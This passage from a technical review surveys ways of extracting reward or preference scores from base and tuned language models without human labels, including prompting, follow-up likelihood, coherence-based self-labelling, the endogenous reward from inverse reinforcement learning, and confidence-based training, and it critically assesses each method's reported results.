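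The safety column has a different problem because both safety prompts that Garg and colleagues used for RewardBench describe the answer as a refusal. If the answer complies with a dangerous request, that description is false, so "No" is the natural reply even if the model can't tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This wording may account for some of Qwen2.5 7B's 85.1%.

For the base Qwen2.5 7B, Li's per-token likelihood scores ranked 72.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.0% for the "Yes" score. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the figures were 69.3% and 53.8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies weight the subsets differently, so small gaps are not meaningful, but there is no sign that asking a base model directly reveals much more than its likelihoods do.

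Garg and colleagues had GPT write candidate prompts and kept those that worked best for the tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 50 labelled examples per category, so base models might do better with prompts chosen for them. The method therefore used some human labels, which came from the same benchmark on which the researchers reported results. The choice of prompt mattered a great deal. Using prompts from randomly chosen categories lowered the tuned Qwen2.5 7B's average from 77.7% to 58.4%. Chat and code lost only a few points, but mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%.

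### The probability of the user's reply

People seldom respond to an answer with "Yes" or "No", but they often thank the writer or complain. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, score an answer by how probable such replies are after it. They wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: whether the assistant understood the user, was engaging and followed instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is one of the positive replies, and "That makes no sense!" is its negative counterpart. The score for each quality is

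score(y) = average log p(positive reply | x, y) − average log p(negative reply | x, y)

and the final score is the average over the three qualities.

Subtracting the negative replies is essential. The full score from the tuned Llama 3 8B ranked an average of 66.4% of pairs correctly across eight preference datasets, compared with 54.7% for positive replies alone and 57.5% for negative replies alone. This is probably because users often don't comment on the answer. For example, a user who receives a recipe may just ask about the oven temperature, so thanks and complaints are both improbable. Subtraction removes this shared effect and leaves how likely thanks are relative to complaints.

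The same model's log-probabilities for the answers themselves ranked 56.3% of the pairs correctly, so the replies added 10 points. The gain was uneven:

| Preference pairs | Answer's log-probability | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| BeaverTails (helpfulness) | 54.7% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaFarm | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 42.6% | 57.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62.9% | 74.6% |
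| RewardBench, easy chat | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Preference Bench | 49.3% | 75.0% |

On the first three sets, the improvement was only 1 to 3 points. Trained reward models did not do very well on these sets either. On HH-RLHF, four of them scored between 62% and 63%. On Stanford Human Preferences, much of the gain may come from avoiding raw likelihood's penalty on long answers, since the prompt method scores the same replies for both answers.

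The score was better at ranking whole chatbots than at comparing single pairs of answers. Across 30 chatbots, the average follow-up score from Llama 3 8B had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with ratings from the Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Averaging hundreds of answers per chatbot removes noise that remains when comparing a single pair. The correlation was only 0.63 when Qwen2 7B supplied the probabilities.

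Zhang and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, reasoning that models learn from chat data how users react to good and bad answers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about pretraining. The method looks well suited to base models, though, because predicting a reply is ordinary text continuation that requires no instruction following, and forum threads contain plenty of thanks and complaints to learn from.

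### Choosing between two labelled options

An influential training method used option probabilities as preference labels well before these papers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They showed a feedback model, typically a pretrained one, a conversation with two possible answers and a written principle for choosing between them. They then took the log-probabilities of the options "(A)" and "(B)" and normalised them. For example, log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0 give normalised probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, so the label records an 82% preference for A.

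Extracting these labels does not change the feedback model. The researchers used the labels to train a separate preference model, which they then used to train the assistant. The feedback model labeled only harmlessness, and humans provided the helpfulness labels.

To check whether such labels could be trusted, Bai and colleagues used 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Pretrained models answered them as multiple-choice questions, and preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored the same answers. Larger pretrained models did better, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. Bai and colleagues expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to compete with the preference models, which implies that the ones they tested fell slightly short. Each comparison had an intended right answer,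 so the test resembles RewardBench more than votes between two acceptable replies.

Putting both answers in one prompt lets the model compare them directly, but many models favour an option because of its position. Garg and colleagues avoided paired prompts for this reason. A simple remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the log-odds. Suppose a model prefers answer 1 by 0.2 nats on its merits and whichever answer is in position A by 0.8 nats. The log-odds for answer 1 are 1.0 when it is option A and −0.6 when it is option B. Averaging them cancels the position effect and leaves 0.2.

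### Labels that predict one another

Base models do badly on single questions about helpfulness partly because the questions are so underspecified. Labelled examples in the prompt would make the task clearer, but people normally provide the labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model produce the labels itself. Each item contains a request, two responses and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. The model labels the claim "True" or "False".

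Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. The measure is called mutual predictability:

M(D) = Σᵢ log p(labelᵢ | itemᵢ, all the other labelled items)

For example, consider four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Labelling only the second and fourth claims true follows a single idea of harmlessness, so a model can infer any label from the other three. If it gave each label a probability of 0.9, M would be −0.42. If the labelling were inconsistent and each label got a probability of 0.6, M would be −2.04.

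Mutual predictability has a degenerate solution, because labelling every claim "True" is perfectly predictable. Wen and colleagues therefore add a consistency rule: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. They maximise

U(D) = α × M(D) − (number of inconsistencies)

with α set to between 20 and 50. The search starts from about eight randomly labelled items. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label that the model considers most probable given the rest, and repairs any contradiction with earlier labels. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers U, so that the search does not get stuck. It can revisit labels later, which is how it recovers from a bad start. With such a large α, a single inconsistency costs very little compared with a loss of predictability, which may be why the researchers found that maximising U alone left many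 contradictions and added the explicit repair step.

On pairs from Alpaca, the base Llama 3.1 70B scored about 50% when asked directly, even with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for pretrained models. After the researchers fine-tuned it on labels from the search, it agreed with the majority vote of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% after fine-tuning on human labels and 65.2% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels. The search itself doesn't require changing the weights, and its labels can go into the prompt as examples instead of being used for fine-tuning. About 160 Alpaca examples fit in the prompt.

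The advantage over human labels is only 2.5 points on 933 test pairs, and the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels pooled four. The gap between 50% and 68% is more important. Nobody gave the model any information about which answers people had preferred, so what it used must have come from pretraining. This is some of the best evidence for the latent-knowledge claim. The model could instead have memorised the labels from contaminated training data, but then we would expect it to do better than chance when asked directly.

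*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours, with the pretrained model as the prior. The most coherent labelling is then the one with the shortest description under that prior, because more probable labels take fewer bits to encode. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it is trained on the largest available sample. However, the labelling that is simplest for the model may not be the one people want.

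Wen and colleagues tested the method on an invented preference for poems about the sun. In each pair, the preferred poem was the one containing the word "sun", but the prompt only asked the model to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. It could also miss less unusual preferences, such as a house style or a minority taste. Without the consistency rule, the search on Alpaca also nearly always gave every item the same label.

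Results with Anthropic's own models suggest another limit. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 pairs labelled by the method. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench, but one trained on production-quality human labels scored higher. The gap was clearest on the hard chat pairs and one of the mathematics sets, where the reward model trained on human labels scored 66% and most of the others were close to chance.

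Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on datasets containing a more noticeable pattern than the one the researcher wants. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 and scored statements by the difference between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative token, such as "Yes" and "No". They also tested linear classifiers on the models' activations. In one experiment, the methods had to identify correct solutions to math problems, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation instead lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2.

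In another experiment, the researchers prompted the model to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. A preference score could fail in the same way. A prompt about helpfulness might produce a score that reflects politeness or political agreement instead, and a researcher without human labels would not notice.

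Most methods were also too confident on questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. An ideal method would score the political claims near the middle of the scale, so almost all the variation would come from the mathematics. The share was below 60% for every method that used no labels for the task. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Human preferences often concern questions on which people disagree, and a score near 0 or 1 on such a question does not show that people agree.

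### Cost, wording, length and earlier tuning

The methods differ most obviously in cost. The table counts the texts that a model must process for one preference pair.

| Method | Texts per pair | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts | 4 | Alpaca-tuned Llama 2 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 2 | Base and tuned |
| Follow-up replies | 2, plus 120 short replies | Tuned only |
| Option labels | 1, or 2 with both orders | Pretrained and tuned |
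| Mutually predictable labels | Many, with other labelled pairs in the prompt | Base |

None of the first four requires the model to generate text. Scoring 60 replies to each answer takes less compute than the number suggests, because software can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every reply. Mutual predictability takes far more compute. Its search averaged only two steps per Alpaca item, but each step changes the examples from which the model has to predict the other labels. Canavan and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less compute, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels a set of items, uses those labels as examples in the prompt, and repeats the process. It produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work by some of the same researchers.

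Wording affects all of these methods, though averaging helps. The "Yes" score depends on a single question, and using prompts from the wrong category lowered its accuracy by 19 points. The follow-up score averages over 60 replies, and removing all the replies for any one quality lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. Liu and colleagues report similar results from a second pair of harmlessness prompts, but they tried only one pair for helpfulness. Someone without labelled examples can at least compute a score with several wordings and check how often the wording changes which response in a pair scores higher.

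Opposed prompts can suffer from length bias because they add up a difference over every token of the answer. Using two prompts of similar form cancels effects that any added prompt would have, but a request for a helpful response may also suggest a long one. The "Yes" score comes from a single token, yet it appears to have a length bias too. RewardBench includes easy and hard subsets of AlpacaEval pairs in which the better answer is usually much longer, and a third subset in which the answers have similar lengths. The base Mistral 7B ranked 20% of the easy pairs and 28% of the hard pairs correctly, but 63% of those matched for length. All six base models did best on the matched subset, though it should have been harder than the easy one. The subsets also differ in which models wrote the answers, so length may not be the only cause. The "Yes" score still needs the same length checks as raw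 likelihood.

Earlier tuning matters most in interpreting these results. It raised the average "Yes" score by 3 to 24 points, depending on the model, and all the follow-up results come from models already trained on instructions and preferences. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on the same lightly tuned models. With 7 or 13 billion parameters, neither method scored above 54% on the original human-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Wen and colleagues had the clearest success with base models, but they had to collect many of the model's judgements and make them consistent with one another before they could use what the model had learned about helpfulness.

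## Reading the model's logits as a reward function

Prompting methods get a preference score by telling the model what kind of answer to look for. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such instructions are unnecessary because the logits of any model trained on next-token prediction already define a reward function. They call it the endogenous reward and compute it without further training. The derivation is sound, but the reward ranks two answers to the same prompt in the same order as their total log-probabilities do.

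### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For example, a program could infer from recordings of skilled drivers how much they value speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The inferred reward can then score behaviour that nobody demonstrated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists several uses of such a reward for language models, including filtering out poor answers and improving prompts.

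Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any recorded behaviour. Researchers usually narrow the choice by assuming that demonstrators choose better actions more often, but not always, with probabilities that rise exponentially with an action's value. Demonstrators almost always take the best action when the temperature, α, is low, and choose almost at random when it is high.

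Text fits this framework well. The situation s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a is the next token, and the new situation s′ is the old text plus that token. Together, s and a fully determine s′. "Offline" inverse reinforcement learning uses only a fixed set of demonstrations, such as a training corpus, without trying out new behaviour.

### From next-token training to a reward

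Let r(s, a) be the reward for writing token a after text s. Two further quantities describe the future:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the longer text, and V combines the Q-values of all possible next tokens. If one token is much better than the rest, V is close to that token's Q-value. A finished answer has a V of zero. The assumption about demonstrators then takes the form of a softmax:

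p(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that scores demonstrations as far as possible above the available alternatives. For an answer of T tokens, it maximises the sum of the token rewards minus V(x), the value of the prompt x. Without subtracting V(x), the algorithm could increase its objective indefinitely by raising every reward.

Rearranging the definition of Q gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), a step known as the inverse soft Bellman operator. If s₁ is the prompt and s_t is the text before token t, the objective for one answer becomes

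Σ_t [Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₁)

This expression subtracts the value of every text from the prompt to the finished answer. The last of these is zero, so we can pair each remaining value with the token that follows it:

Σ_t [Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)] = α Σ_t log p(y_t | s_t)

The right-hand side is α times the log-probability of the answer, which is what next-token training maximises. A network that solves one problem therefore solves the other, and its logits act as the Q-values. The endogenous reward of a token is its logit minus the V computed from the logits at the next position, or equivalently

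r(s_t, y_t) = α log p(y_t | s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

Adding up the rewards over the whole answer cancels every V except the first:

total reward = α log p(y | x) + V(x)

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, X and Y, every answer is two tokens long, and α is 1. The logits of X and Y are 2 and 0 after the prompt, 0 and 1 after X, and both 1 after Y.

| Answer | First token's reward | Second token's reward | Total reward | Log-probability |
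|---|---|---|---|---|
| XY | 2 − 1.31 = 0.69 | 1 | 1.69 | −0.44 |
| YX | 0 − 1.69 = −1.69 | 1 | −0.69 | −2.82 |

Each total reward is 2.13 above the log-probability, because V(x) is 2.13 for both answers. XY beats YX by 2.38 on either measure.

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cannot affect a comparison between two answers to that prompt. The constant α changes the size of the gap between their rewards but not its sign. With α = 1, the endogenous reward gives exactly the same predictions in the Bradley–Terry formula as the raw total log-probability. The theory therefore reinterprets the raw score without replacing it, and the score is still biased against long answers and toward common wording.

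The rewards for single tokens would be new information, but the logits do not determine them uniquely. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), who derived an earlier version of the reward in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, point out that adding a constant to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts the token rewards. If the two logits after X were 5 and 6 instead of 0 and 1, the first token's reward in XY would fall from 0.69 to −4.31, and the second's would rise from 1 to 6. The total would stay at 1.69. Hao and colleagues prove that such shifts do not change which policy (rule for choosing the next token) is best, but the shifts make it risky to judge a single token by its reward.

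*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows where this freedom comes from. Its version of inverse reinforcement learning adds a second term to the ordinary next-token loss. This term penalises the square of the token rewards, which ties the values at neighbouring positions together. Next-token training is the special case in which the second term has zero weight. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, including the term brought small gains in performance and more varied output, so next-token training does not capture everything that inverse reinforcement learning can.

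### Whose reward the text reveals

The theorems of Li, Xu and colleagues assume that the training text was written by an expert whose choices were optimal for the true reward, in the softened sense above. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the conditions for the result.

A web corpus has millions of authors, who write to inform, sell, joke or win arguments. Their combined text is still optimal for some reward, because any distribution of text is optimal for its own log-probability. That reward only reflects what people write, and whether they would approve of it is a separate, empirical question. The recovered reward therefore scores a popular misconception, or "I don't know what malaria is", above a better answer whenever the model assigns it a higher probability.

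The first theorem concerns the preferences that the reward predicts. Let ε be the largest difference, over all texts and tokens, between the log-probabilities that the expert and the model assign. The predicted chance that one answer beats another then differs from the chance under the true reward by at most

αTε / 2

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 is uninformative, and the bound reaches 1 with α = 1, a 200-token answer and ε = 0.01. Guaranteeing an error below 5 percentage points would require an ε of 0.0005. Because ε is a worst case, a single rare word can determine its value. If the expert uses a word once in a million times and the model gives it a probability of one in two million, ε is at least 0.69 and the bound is 69. A very small α would tighten the bound, but only by pushing all the predictions towards 50%.

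The second theorem concerns reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward. When a model copies an expert, one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes. The known limit on how far its total reward can fall short of the expert's therefore grows with the square of the answer's length. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that after reinforcement learning the limit grows only in proportion to length. For a 200-token answer with true rewards between 0 and 1 per token, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, their proof gives limits of about 284 for copying and 4 for reinforcement learning. The shortfall can't exceed 200 in this case, so the limit for copying is uninformative, while the limit for reinforcement learning is quite strong.

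However, a smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the actual error is smaller. The theorem also measures the shortfall using the reward that the expert is assumed to pursue. Without a bonus for variety, the policy that maximises the endogenous reward gives the most probable answer every time. This would be an improvement if the people who wrote the training text had made optimal choices for what readers want. The likelihood trap is evidence against that, since people rated GPT-2's most probable continuations poorly. The theorem needs the model to match the writers accurately and the writers to optimise for what the raters like, so at least one of these conditions failed for GPT-2.

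### Tests of the endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the subtly wrong answer has a more elaborate style than the correct one. The table compares the endogenous reward with two trained reward models and two ways of asking a model to judge the answers.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
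|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward (trained, 8B) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| "Is this a good response?" | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 64.6% |
| "Is response 2 better?" | 55.1% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 51.7% | 61.4% |

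The endogenous reward beat the best trained model in the comparison by 0.1 points, which is effectively a tie. It scored 15 points higher on chat but lower in the other three subjects. The averaging method affects the result by more than this lead. The printed average is the mean of the easy, normal and hard scores, and averaging the four subjects instead gives the endogenous reward 71.5%. On hard pairs it did no better than chance, so it was poor at recognising the right answer when style favoured the wrong one.

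The endogenous reward and both verdict methods used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned on instructions and preferences. Because the three methods share a model, the results help compare ways of extracting a score from a tuned model, but they do not show that next-token prediction on ordinary text produces a good reward model.

The prompt also differed from what the theory describes. Li, Xu and colleagues put both the question and the candidate answer inside the user's message, under the headings "Query" and "Response". On RM-Bench, the only other text was the model's default system prompt. The score therefore reflects how likely the answer is as text a user writes under that heading, rather than as the assistant's reply. Developers usually tune chat models only on the assistant's words, so probabilities in the user's message may have changed less from pretraining. Scoring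 the same answers as the assistant's reply would show how much their placement matters.

The score was a weighted sum of the token rewards. The t-th token had a weight of 0.93^(t−1), with a minimum of 0.03, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. The first token thus counts 33 times as much as any token after the 49th, and in a 500-token answer the first 49 tokens have about half of the total weight. This reduces the effect of length, which may have helped, but the values at successive positions no longer cancel. In the two-token example, the weighted score of XY is 1.62. Adding 5 to both logits after X lowers it to 1.27, although the model's probabilities don't change. A large enough constant would rank YX first. Li, Xu and colleagues report no RM-Bench result for the unweighted sum, so we can't tell how much of the 70.2% is due to the weighting.

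On Multifaceted-Bench, whose prompts describe the style or values a user wants, the reward was right on 55.0% to 63.2% of pairs across the benchmark's five parts. Asking the model which response was better gave 54.7% to 57.7%. Prompts had the strongest effect on a dataset of preferences in four fields, where the model received a system prompt for one field and was tested on all four.

| System prompt | Academic pairs | Business pairs | Literature and art pairs | Entertainment pairs |
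|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Business | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Literature and art | 32.0% | 32.9% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
| Entertainment | 30.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 72.1% |

Every prompt worked best on its own field. With the entertainment prompt, the score ranked the answer that academics preferred higher in only 30% of academic pairs, so changing the prompt reversed many rankings. This supports the conditional claim for a frozen model, but the test may be easy. The prompts came from the paper that introduced the dataset. If they also guided the writing of the preferred answers, the score may mostly have reflected which prompt produced each answer. Pairs written under opposed prompts have the same problem.

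The third experiment did use a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers pretrained it heavily on mathematics. One copy, with fixed weights, supplied the rewards while the researchers trained another by reinforcement learning. The trained copy's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 on Minerva.

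Some of this gain may come from learning to stay on topic and stop, which would raise accuracy even without better mathematics. In the example that Li, Xu and colleagues give, the untrained model failed to solve the problem and then drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. The comparison also has no control trained on random rewards or on another simple measure. More importantly, the base model was tested only on problems with right answers, and the tests on preference pairs used a tuned model, so neither experiment shows that a base model's endogenous reward agrees with human choices.

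In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the endogenous reward with other methods of training Qwen2.5-72B. Training with the endogenous reward raised accuracy on difficult mathematics problems from 46.2% to 53.9%, compared with 48.5% for DPO and 56.8% for a method in which the model verifies its answers. They argue that the reward has a "mimetic bias" because it measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. Their own method reached 65.2%, but it first discards sampled solutions that fail a check, so likelihood alone does not explain its advantage.

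### Corrections for length

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same sum and then divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The derivation does not justify this step. The paper describes it as avoiding a bias towards longer answers, although the total normally favours shorter ones. The average is a practical correction, and the equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning applies only to the total.

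Researchers used the average log-likelihood to train a small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, from a larger one, Gemma-2-9B-IT. The small model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the larger model scored them. The researchers converted the scores into probabilities for every possible ranking of the four answers, then trained the small model so that its own average log-likelihoods implied similar probabilities. Unlike a list of winners and losers, these probabilities preserve information about how close the answers were.

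The average log-likelihood alone helped only a little. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges answers and the score adjusts for their length, the small model's win rate rose from 39.5% to 41.6%. It rose to 49.6% when the researchers also asked the larger model to choose the best answer from a lettered list and combined the two scores:

score = 0.2 × average log-likelihood + 0.8 × log p(choosing the answer)

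About four-fifths of the improvement came from adding the explicit choice. Gu and colleagues explain the weakness of likelihood by noting that "pros and cons" and "cons and pros" mean the same thing but differ greatly in frequency. Both models had been through instruction tuning, so even the small gain from likelihood can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) test the total more directly in *Beyond Imitation*. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 example answers and proved that this training, too, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the fine-tuned model's total log-probability as the reward. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the fine-tuned model's in only 40% to 51% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test. Training on the total therefore made the model worse in nearly every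 case, probably because the total penalizes longer answers.

Subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning improved the results, with win rates between 55% and 67%. The subtraction removes much of the length effect and leaves a measure of what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning. In one example, a worker's overtime rate is 1.2 times the usual rate, but the solution multiplies by 2.2. The corrected reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. This signal is useful, but it comes from the example answers. It also requires two models, as DPO's implicit reward does, so a frozen base model cannot provide it on its own.

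Li, Vu and colleagues also tested discount factors from 0.93 to 1.00, where lower values give less weight to later rewards. All four models did best at 1.00, which means no discount and is the only value at which the equivalence holds. The weighting that Li, Xu and colleagues used to rank answers on RM-Bench may therefore be a poor choice for training.

### Sharpening

Training a model to maximise its own log-probability cannot give it new information, but it can make existing information easier to use. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. A model can compute the probability of a given answer quickly, while finding its most probable answer is computationally intractable in the worst case. Sharpening moves the model's output towards that answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum is

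new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If one answer is three times as probable as another, it becomes nine times as probable at β = 1 and about 177,000 times as probable at β = 0.1. The ranking of the answers never changes, so sharpening helps only if the model already tends to give better answers higher probability.

On problems with definite answers, the responses a model assigns higher likelihood are often more accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. For every combination of model and task, this was more accurate than taking a single random sample. Correct answers also tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Gains over greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, were less consistent. Every model improved on at least one task, but some got worse as the number of samples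 grew.

The failures had two causes. Llama 3.2 3B was too weak for its probabilities to identify good answers. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the method often chose short answers from GPT-3.5 that skipped the reasoning needed to reach the right result. Average log-likelihood and majority voting usually brought larger gains than total log-likelihood.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers, so that one sample could replace 50. In relative terms, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy was 19% higher than with greedy decoding on the harder MATH problems, 12% higher on a logic test and only 2% higher on GSM8K. The study included no pure base models and no tasks involving human preferences.

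Sharpening also depends on how often the model produces its best answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse of that answer's probability. A number or a multiple-choice letter may have a probability of one in ten, but the probability of any particular essay is so close to zero that 50 samples will not come close to the most probable one. The likelihood trap suggests that finding the most probable essay might not be desirable.

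### Training on a model's own confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a model's self-certainty as the only reward, rather than the probability of the text it writes. At each position, self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even split across the vocabulary, as a KL divergence. An even split scores 0 and a lopsided one scores higher, whichever token the model writes. Training samples several answers to a question, compares their self-certainty, and makes those that score higher more likely.

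*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and science questions with a related reward, low entropy. Accuracy rose along with confidence. Random rewards of 0 and 1 did clearly worse than three rewards based on confidence or agreement, so the improvement did not come merely from further training. However, this model, too, had already been tuned.

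*PRISM* (2026) observes that the common confidence rewards all ultimately reduce entropy, moving the model's probabilities towards a single option, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes them similarly. This can raise accuracy if the right answer is already the most likely one. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30%, concentrating all the probability on the most likely answer raises accuracy to 100%. If the right answer has 30% and a popular misconception has 50%, the same training lowers accuracy to zero.

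*DE-Venus* (2026) warns that a model can be confident but wrong, and that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) makes the same point about mistaken chains of reasoning and combines self-certainty with training on worked examples from a stronger model.

The reward may also stop separating good answers from bad ones as training changes the model, as *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) points out. The paper cites evidence that optimising self-certainty can cause entropy collapse, in which the model gives nearly all its probability to a few outputs. If the reward comes from the model being trained, the model can increase the reward just by becoming more confident in whatever it writes. Computing the reward with a frozen copy prevents this, but can still steer the model towards the copy's most probable answers.

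Human preferences are harder to predict this way than mathematical correctness because a request may have many good answers, and the model's confidence in one of them is a poor predictor of whether people would like it. The successes on reasoning problems are therefore weak evidence that confidence can be used to choose between two essays or two pieces of advice.

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger for the endogenous reward. If a model has learned undesirable biases from its data, training it on its own reward could amplify them, because the model would reward outputs that fit its learned patterns even when they are false or harmful. They suggest occasionally correcting the model with high-quality human feedback or a rule-based check. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the separate reward-modelling stage is now obsolete, since someone would still have to collect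 judgements that do not come from the model.

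## Generating preferred answers without fine-tuning

Developers can use a score to pick the better of two drafts, but the model has to write good drafts first. They normally fine-tune a model until its first draft is usually acceptable. Without fine-tuning, they can put examples in the prompt, select from many drafts, or change how the model samples its words. They can also label the pretraining text by quality, which takes the most work because it requires training a new model.

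### A few examples in the prompt

A base model given only a question may repeat it, add more questions, or answer in a way that few readers would like. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a method that puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every question. This text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers. The answers open in a friendly tone, list their points where that suits the question, and close with a short summary. One sample question is how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and practical suggestions while explaining the ethical problem.

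The test of URIAL used 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to the harmful ones. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of its RLHF-trained chat version. Mistral 7B with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's score from 2.90 to 4.33, still below the 4.47 of its chat version.

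Much of the gain came from the style of the examples. Ordinary examples in a plain style raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people tend to find better organised and more engaging. The examples therefore reflect preferences that OpenAI had already trained into its own models. A base model can clearly follow these preferences when the prompt demonstrates them, but the experiment doesn't show that it could identify the style people like without the examples.

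The same paper compared base and tuned models token by token. The researchers had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token in the same context. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". However, the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so these figures don't measure how closely its own answers would match. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three. At each of these, a base model writing alone would probably choose a different token, and the rest of its answer could differ too.

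*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
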